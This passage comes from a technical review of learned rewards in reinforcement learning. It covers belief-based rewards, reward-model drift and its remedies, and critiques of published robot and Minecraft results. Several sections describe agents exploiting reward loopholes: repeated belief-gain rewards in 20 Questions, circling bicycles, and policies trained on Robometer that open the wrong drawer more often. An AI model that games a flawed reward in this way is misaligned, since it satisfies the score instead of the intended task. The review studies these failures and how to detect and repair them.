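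Adding cameras helped more than adding comparisons from the same position. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine did better with a poor main view and two extra cameras than with a clear view alone. But the order of the cameras still affected the results, so the models were not simply combining everything visible.

All the models in this benchmark were frozen, so the results give no information about score drift.

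### Rewards based on beliefs

Researchers usually represent a partly hidden state with a *belief*, which gives a probability to each state that could explain everything the agent has seen. In the closed drawer example, two robots can see the same drawer and hold different beliefs because they saw different things earlier. A robot that saw someone put a cup inside might give a probability of 0.9 to the cup still being there, while one that saw someone take a cup out might give that state a probability of 0.1.

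Suppose being in front of the drawer is worth 1 if the cup is inside and 0 if it isn't. The expected reward is 0.9 for the first robot and 0.1 for the second. A model that scores only the current image must give both robots the same score. If the two histories are equally common, the best score it can give is 0.5, and further training can't improve it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) describes this as structural misspecification. A pairwise model has the same problem if both of its images show the closed drawer.

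*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a combination lock that clicks only when every digit so far is correct. The lock always looks the same, so the value of the next digit depends on all the earlier ones. The theory also covers human judges whose mood or confidence changes as they watch. Kausik and colleagues proved that, in this setting, a simple conversion of comparisons into single-score feedback can leave the agent with an average loss that doesn't shrink to zero with more attempts. They then constructed a conversion that works for a large class of learning algorithms.

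#### When belief errors stay small

A reward model that uses beliefs has to estimate them, and those estimates can accumulate errors too. The program updates its belief after each observation with a learned model of how the environment changes and what the agent sees, so an error in that learned model affects every update.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove a bound on the result. Let *c* limit the new error from one update, and let α limit the share of the old error that remains. The average belief error after *t* updates is then at most

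$$c + \alpha c + \alpha^2 c + \dots + \alpha^{t-1}c = \frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c$$

If *c* is 0.01 and α is 0.75, the average error never exceeds 0.04, however long the task lasts. If α were 1, the bound would grow by 0.01 at each step and reach 1.0 after 100 steps, like the accumulated error from a constant bias in a chain of pairwise judgements.

The value of α depends on how quickly the environment forgets its past:

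$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)$$

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action from two different states. It is 1 if the starting state makes no difference and 0 if the two sets of outcomes never overlap. κ_Φ measures the overlap between the observations that different states produce. With κ_P = 0.7 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75.

Many robot tasks don't meet this condition. Suppose a robot waits beside a closed drawer that may or may not contain a cup. Waiting doesn't change what is in the drawer, so the two possible states never lead to the same next state. κ_P is therefore 0 and α is at least 1, and the theorem gives no lasting guarantee. The errors may still stay small, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and opening the drawer would correct the belief at once. But the guarantee applies best to environments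 where the hidden state soon stops depending on its earlier values, and long tasks are often difficult because hidden facts persist.

Zolnouri and Cayci separate the error in the learned reward into three parts, which come from too few comparison labels, wrong beliefs about the environment's hidden state, and regularisation. Collecting more labels reduces the first part but not the second. To reduce the error from wrong beliefs, researchers need a better model of the environment or a better way to infer its hidden state.

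#### Rewarding a change in belief

Language agents offer a way to test belief-based rewards without building a separate model of the environment. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained agents to play 20 Questions, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. During training, the program knows the word. After each answer, it measures the probability *b*ₜ that the agent's own language model gives to the right word, based on the whole conversation so far. The change in belief is

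$$\Delta_t = \log b_t - \log b_{t-1}$$

If a question in a word-guessing game raises the probability of the right word from 0.01 to 0.04, the log probability rises by log 4, or about 1.39. This change compares two moments, but it is also the difference between two single-state scores, where the state is the conversation so far. Errors in the intermediate scores therefore cancel when the changes are summed over a whole game.

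Auzina and colleagues had to decide how to scale these changes, because a logarithm has no lower limit and a single bad answer can produce a very large negative number. They compared five schemes:

| Scheme | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Use the change as it is | Noticeably worse |
| Compress large changes with a tanh function | Noticeably worse |
| Normalise with a lagged copy of the policy | Noticeably worse |
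| Keep only increases and rescale them to a fixed range | Slightly worse than the best |
| Keep increases and set decreases to zero | Best and most stable |

The unmodified change often produced large negative rewards that outweighed the reward for finding the word. The tanh function avoided that but made the rewards for useful and less useful questions too similar.

The winning scheme loses the cancellation between gains and losses that makes differences attractive in theory. If belief rises from 0.01 to 0.04, falls back and rises again, the agent receives a reward of 1.39 twice for the same progress. The same loophole let an agent earn reward by riding a bicycle in circles. The training method makes the loophole harder to exploit by comparing each question with those from 15 other attempts at the same turn, so a question that lowers the agent's belief will usually count as worse than average,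 even if it sets up a later gain. The method also penalizes extra turns and repeated questions, and each game ends after 20 questions.

With this reward, an agent based on a 4-billion-parameter model found 33.7% of the words in the test set. The same model found 24.4% after training with a reward for the final result but not for changes in belief, and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 24.8%, 16.5% and 10.0%. A weight of 0.1 on the change in belief worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above.

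These results support rewarding change in a partly hidden task if the comparison includes the full history. They also depend on knowing the right answer during training, which is easy in a guessing game but often impossible when an agent explores an unfamiliar place.

The reward in these experiments also changed during training because it came from the language model that was learning to play. The same question could receive a different reward after every update. Computing the reward with a lagged copy of the policy slowed this change but trained a worse agent. That version also allowed large negative rewards, so the comparison does not show whether the slower change helped or hurt.

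## Does a steadier reward produce a better policy?

Large changes in the reward can leave a policy unaffected; doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Whether drift in the reward does harm depends largely on the learning algorithm, which may still be using old rewards, and on whether the agent can end an episode early.

### How drift reaches the agent

The critic learns from rewards the agent has already received, so it still predicts the old reward after the reward model changes. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) describes this problem for PPO and similar algorithms, which discard old experience but keep the critic. Suppose an update raises every reward by 0.1 in a task that never ends. With a discount of 0.99, the correct value of every state rises by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. Until the critic's predictions rise to match, every action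 turns out better than predicted, including the bad ones. If each round of training replaces every prediction with the new reward plus the discounted old prediction for the next state, 37% of the gap remains after 100 rounds.

An uneven change in the reward can harm the policy more than a uniform one. Suppose an update to the reward model lowers the score for standing in front of a cow from 0.6 to 0. An agent that walks up to the cow then gets less reward than the critic predicted, so it may become less likely to approach cows, even though no other action is better.

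Old rewards can also reach the agent through a replay buffer. For its robot-arm, rope, water and pole tasks, VLM-AR3L uses the SAC algorithm with a buffer of up to 500,000 transitions. The reward models update every 1,000 steps. If the program never recomputed the stored rewards, a full buffer would mix rewards from 500 versions of the reward model.

#### When a constant shift matters

A constant shift, like the constant bias in a chain of pairwise judgements, is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but it rewards delay if finishing the task ends the episode. With a shift of 0.1 per step, an agent that could finish now for a bonus of 10 can instead wait 400 steps and collect an extra 40. Discounting weakens this incentive, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a shift of 0.1 still makes waiting as valuable as finishing, and any larger shift makes waiting better. A negative shift rewards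 ending the episode sooner, so an agent that can end it by dying may learn to die early.

Christiano and colleagues removed episodes of varying length from their experiments, though for a different reason. An agent can learn something about the task from an episode that ends when a robot falls over, and they wanted it to learn only from people's judgements, so they replaced these endings with penalties. Fixed lengths also ensure that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

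The extended version of *Robometer* adapts its reward of progress minus 1 to a task with two stages. At each step, the robot receives its progress score minus 2 in the first stage and minus 1 in the second. Because progress lies between 0 and 1, the reward ranges from −2 to −1 in the first stage and from −1 to 0 in the second, so no error in the progress score can make it worthwhile to stay in the first stage.

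#### When a change of scale matters

Many algorithms give the agent an *entropy bonus*, extra reward for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps exploring. If the learned rewards shrink and the bonus doesn't, the agent acts more randomly.

In SAC, the policy aims to choose each action with a probability proportional to

$$e^{Q/\alpha}$$

where *Q* is the critic's value for the action and α is the weight of the bonus. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than the only alternative, and α is 0.5. The agent should choose the better action 88% of the time. If normalisation shrinks the difference to 0.32, as it did to the gaps between cow scores in the earlier example, the figure falls to 65%. If the difference grows to 2, it rises to 98%, and the agent hardly explores. Some versions of SAC adjust α during training, which offsets part of this effect.

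### Remedies for a changing reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games. They note that they could have adjusted the learning rate and entropy bonus instead of using the smaller value. For the robots, they also set an entropy bonus because their algorithm might otherwise explore too little while the reward was changing. They collected labels less often as training went on, halving the rate for the robots after two million steps, which left fewer new labels to change the reward model late in training.

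*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) covers methods that subtract a running average from the reward, which removes a common offset. Many algorithms instead normalise at a later stage, by rescaling the *advantage*, the estimate of how much better an action is than the critic expected. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives changes in the policy and errors in the critic as reasons for doing this. If an out-of-date critic makes every action look 0.1 better than it is, subtracting the average advantage removes the error. Dividing by the standard deviation removes a change of scale, so the entropy bonus keeps its relative weight.

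*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for returns, the discounted totals of reward from each step onwards. If the program normalises the returns in each round of training, scaling or shifting them all equally doesn't affect standard policy-gradient learning. But shifting the reward at each step changes the returns of long episodes more than those of short ones, so normalisation can't remove the incentive to delay. It also can't correct a reward model that has begun to rank the wrong state higher.

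#### Recomputing stored rewards

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recomputes every stored reward after each update to the reward model, a form of relabelling that RL-VLM-F later adopted. The critic still has to adjust to the new rewards, but the stored rewards are all consistent with each other.

Lee and colleagues tested this with an automatic judge that compared clips according to the task's true reward. Relabelling clearly improved learning over ten runs of a task where a four-legged robot had to walk. With 1,400 comparisons, the full method matched SAC trained on the true reward in three simulated movement tasks. A version that used PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more comparisons.

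These results suggest that single-state scores don't need to stay fixed. PEBBLE's reward model scored individual states and actions, and retraining changed it throughout the early part of policy learning, but the agent still learned as well as it did from a fixed reward. However, the judge made no mistakes, so retraining on a VLM's labels might change the reward model in more harmful ways.

#### Using the changing score only as a potential

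Müller and Kudenko (2026) combine relabelling with potential-based shaping in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They train a single-state model on VLM comparisons, as RL-VLM-F does, but use its score only as a potential to shape a reward for finishing the task. After each update, they recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer. These rewards then all come from the same potential, so the fixed-potential theorem applies to the buffer until the next update.

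They pass the score through a sigmoid function, which limits it to between 0 and 1, and multiply the result by 0.9. A state that ends the episode has a potential of 0. If the agent finishes from a state with the highest possible potential, it still receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so finishing always earns a positive reward.

Shaping reduces the harm from both wrong labels and drift, so Müller and Kudenko use small, cheap VLMs. They report that the learned potential sped up learning in two sets of simulated robot tasks.

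### A test in which only the stability changed

Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of drift itself in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using teams of agents that share one reward. In their main task, Simple Spread, the agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding.

A small language model turns an instruction such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage" into five weights between 0 and 5. Each weight applies to a hand-written measure of the team's situation, such as how close the agents are to landmarks or to each other. The weighted sum is the potential used for reward shaping. When the weights change during training, the rewards already in the replay buffer, which holds 5,000 episodes, still reflect the old weights.

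The researchers trained teams with QMIX, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and repeated each experiment with five random starting points. In Simple Spread, teams succeeded 74.4% of the time without shaping. Success fell to 15.2% when the weights could change abruptly, but rose to 86.7% when the program smoothed the changes with a moving average.

The shaping rewards were only about 5% as large as the task's own reward, so they did not simply outweigh it. Keddouri and colleagues attribute the harm to several effects of the changing potential: shaping terms that no longer cancel, contradictory rewards in the buffer, a target that moves faster than the critic can follow, and unstable value estimates. Smoothing reduces all of them, so the result doesn't show which one caused the harm.

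The effect depended on the task. In a food-gathering game, teams succeeded only 0.1% of the time without shaping. Every form of shaping made the task learnable, and smoothed shaping raised the success rate to 95.9%. In a simple combat task from the video game StarCraft, teams already succeeded 98.8% of the time without shaping. Smoothed shaping raised this to 99.9%, while abrupt changes made the results more variable without improving them.

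This is good evidence that a steadier reward can produce a much better policy when the algorithm reuses old rewards. It is weaker evidence about learned reward models, because the reward changed through new weights on hand-written measures rather than retraining on new images, and because relabelling might have prevented much of the damage. The experiment also had no pairwise reward, so it shows that slowing the changes in a single-state score can help, but not whether replacing that score with a pairwise one would.

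### VLM-AR3L's policies

In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen and colleagues compared their combined reward with RL-VLM-F's single-state reward on ten tasks, using labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash for both. For each method and task, they trained three policies from different random starting points. They report testing the best saved version of each policy in five episodes.

Both methods had a success rate of 1.00 on six tasks: pole balancing, rope straightening, moving a glass of water, and three robot-arm tasks. VLM-AR3L did better on the four Minecraft tasks:

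| Task | Hand-written reward | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting a spider | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.36 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| Milking a cow | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.32 | 0.95 ± 0.00 |
| Shearing a sheep | 0.67 ± 0.25 | 0.47 ± 0.38 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| Hunting a cow | 0.58 ± 0.33 | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |

The gains are large, but three runs per method are too few to measure them well. Chen and colleagues call the ± values standard errors, but they look more like standard deviations. One baseline's 0.67 ± 0.47, for example, is exactly the mean and standard deviation of two successful runs and one failed run. If the ± values are standard deviations, the gap on the milking task is about twice its standard error, and the other three gaps are smaller relative to theirs. No single gap is conclusive, but all four favour VLM-AR3L, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the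 methods were equally good and the tasks independent.

The description of the test also doesn't match the table. With five episodes, each run's success rate has to be a multiple of 0.2, so three runs can't all score 0.95. Either the researchers used more episodes for some results or the table contains an error.

Choosing the best saved policy can favor one that was lucky in testing. Suppose researchers test 20 saved versions in five episodes each, and every version has a 50% chance of success per episode. The chance that at least one version succeeds four or five times is 98%. If researchers used the same episodes to choose the version and report its success rate, the reported rates would be too high for both methods. Choosing the best version also hides cases where a policy learns the task and later gets worse, which is one of the most likely effects of drift. The learning curves plot the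 hand-written reward at every checkpoint, so they are more useful for detecting this decline.

#### Is drift the reason for the gap?

Chen and colleagues attribute RL-VLM-F's weaker results to its single-state scores, which they consider less robust when the agent reaches new states. Several features of their results don't fit a simple explanation based on drift.

The hand-written reward doesn't change during training, yet policies trained on it milked the cow only 38% of the time. Policies trained on RL-VLM-F's changing reward succeeded 50% of the time. The results are noisy enough that the true order could be reversed, but stability clearly wasn't enough to make the hand-written reward effective.

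The choice of algorithms is also hard to reconcile with drift as the main cause. The six tasks on which the methods tied used SAC, which is more exposed to old rewards because it learns from a replay buffer. RL-VLM-F reduces that exposure by relabelling. The four Minecraft tasks used PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. Chen and colleagues kept the default PPO settings in stable-baselines3, apart from an entropy bonus of 0.01. Those defaults normalise advantages, so a change in reward scale should do little harm. Forgetting, a stale critic and incentives to delay could still matter.

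Minecraft is also the only one of the seven tasks in which the policy receives only the last four camera images instead of exact measurements, such as the pole's angle or the positions of points along the rope. Episode length can't explain the difference in results by itself, because the robot-arm and Minecraft episodes are both 500 steps long.

The two methods also use different image networks in Minecraft. RL-VLM-F scores images with ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. VLM-AR3L's pairwise model uses a network with about 180,000, judging by its listed layers. Chen and colleagues don't specify which network their own single-state model uses. About a fifth of the labels from Gemini, the VLM, were wrong in tests on the Minecraft tasks, and the smaller network may have been less likely to memorise such mistakes.

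The free zero point could also hurt RL-VLM-F even if its scores stopped drifting after the first few updates. Its Minecraft network has no output limits, so scores might settle mostly above zero in one run and mostly below it in another. If success ends the episode, mostly positive scores reward the agent for delaying success, while mostly negative scores reward it for finishing sooner. This difference could produce the wide spread between RL-VLM-F's runs.

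RL-VLM-F has done poorly in other evaluations for reasons unrelated to drift. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested it on household tasks with as few as 75 comparisons per task, and attributes its failures to having so few labels. The paper's own method learns from absolute ratings and beat all the alternatives on six of seven tasks, so replacing comparisons with ratings helped even though the reward was not pairwise. VLM-AR3L collected far more labels, so a shortage is less likely to explain its results.

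### What the ablations add

The combined reward does better than either part alone. This comparison comes closest to isolating the pairwise model's effect, because all three versions belong to the same system. But dropping the pairwise reward removes both its information about direction and any stability it provides, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Chen and colleagues found that subtracting one single-state score from another did worse than the pairwise network, but they used labels from Phi-3.5-Vision, not Gemini. With the prompt they used for training, Phi-3.5-Vision labelled only 50% to 69% of test pairs correctly on eight of the ten tasks, so the scores may have been unusually noisy.

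Chen and colleagues also queried the VLM directly at every step instead of training a network. The VLM was frozen, so its judgement of a given pair could vary only through randomness in its answers. But it trained worse policies than the pairwise network, which kept changing. They argue that training the network on many comparisons averages out some of the VLM's errors.

#### Better labels did not always give better policies

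The researchers also trained the full system with labels from three different VLMs. The table compares label accuracy, measured with the prompts they used in training, with the success of the resulting policies:

| Task | Gemini labels | Phi-3.5 labels | Policy with Gemini | Policy with Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a ball into a goal | 73% | 52% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opening a drawer | 84% | 54% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
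| Moving a glass of water | 58% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Milking a cow | 78% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Shearing a sheep | 80% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Hunting a cow | 76% | 66% | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Phi-3.5 was more accurate than Gemini on the cow-milking and sheep-shearing pairs, but its policies did worse. On two robot-arm tasks, its labels were barely better than guesses and the policies still succeeded every time. The 100 test pairs may not resemble the pairs that the program draws during training. A VLM could label most of the test pairs correctly and still make the same mistake whenever the agent stands beside a sheep, and the policy might learn to exploit that mistake.

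With labels from MiniCPM-o 2.6, another small open model, success at milking fell to 0.43. Changing only the labelling model therefore lowered success by 0.52, more than the 0.45 gap between VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that a policy's performance reflects the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together. A higher success rate can't show that a steadier reward was responsible unless the other parts stay the same.

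Researchers could isolate the effect of drift by starting with a fixed reward that already trains good policies. At each scheduled update, they would shift or rescale the reward without changing the order in which it ranks states. One group of agents would train on the changing reward and another on the original. The difference between the groups would measure the harm from drift, and repeating the test with relabelling or normalisation would show how much of that harm each remedy prevents. A third group could train on a reward that temporarily reverses the order of some familiar states, to imitate forgetting.

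### A steady reward can reinforce the wrong behaviour

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against frozen reward models, so the reward for a given attempt never changed. In their main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer when the upper one is already partly open. An attempt is a *wrong-object failure* if the robot opens the upper drawer further and fails to open the middle one.

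The initial policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and committed a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO on different rewards, using 5,040 practice attempts per run. The table shows the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy:

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
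| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three rewards were equally steady, but training with the learned ones made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, while training with the simulator's reward had no clear effect on how often it did so. On a real robot arm, wrong-object failures also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer but only to 10.0% after training with true completion.

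A researcher could easily miss this, because success also rose. Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test, ranking a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. Robometer ranked successes above wrong-object failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

#### Why both outcomes increased

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards the policy but penalises it for moving far from its starting behaviour. The best policy under those conditions multiplies the original probability of each attempt by

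$$e^{r/\beta}$$

where *r* is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace.

Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. As a simplified example, suppose every attempt gets its group's average score and β is 0.5. Success then rises from 17% to about 30%, and wrong-object failures rise from 14% to about 23%, both replacing attempts in which the robot achieved little. Wrong-object failures can increase even if the reward model scores opening the right drawer higher, as long as it scores opening the wrong one above doing almost nothing.

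The problem was worse in a second task, as the formula also predicted. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was in that position, and eliminated them when the cubes were swapped.

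A pairwise model that can't tell which drawer the instruction names could make the same mistake, and make it consistently after every update.

#### Checking the reward before training

Researchers can check for this problem before training a policy. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy, have a person or simulator identify the wrong-object failures, and score every attempt with the reward model. They flag the reward if those failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training.

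Wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting behaviour. Training more gently therefore reduced these failures but didn't solve the problem, which required changing the reward.

The repair uses the simulator to remove credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its original position, renders the images again and scores them with the same frozen Robometer. If the policy wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer closed, so the policy earns nothing for opening it. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with a reward for true completion. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

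When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the final images without resetting the objects, wrong-object failures still increased, which confirmed that the reset made the difference. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because robots that opened the right drawer often nudged the others and so got no reward.
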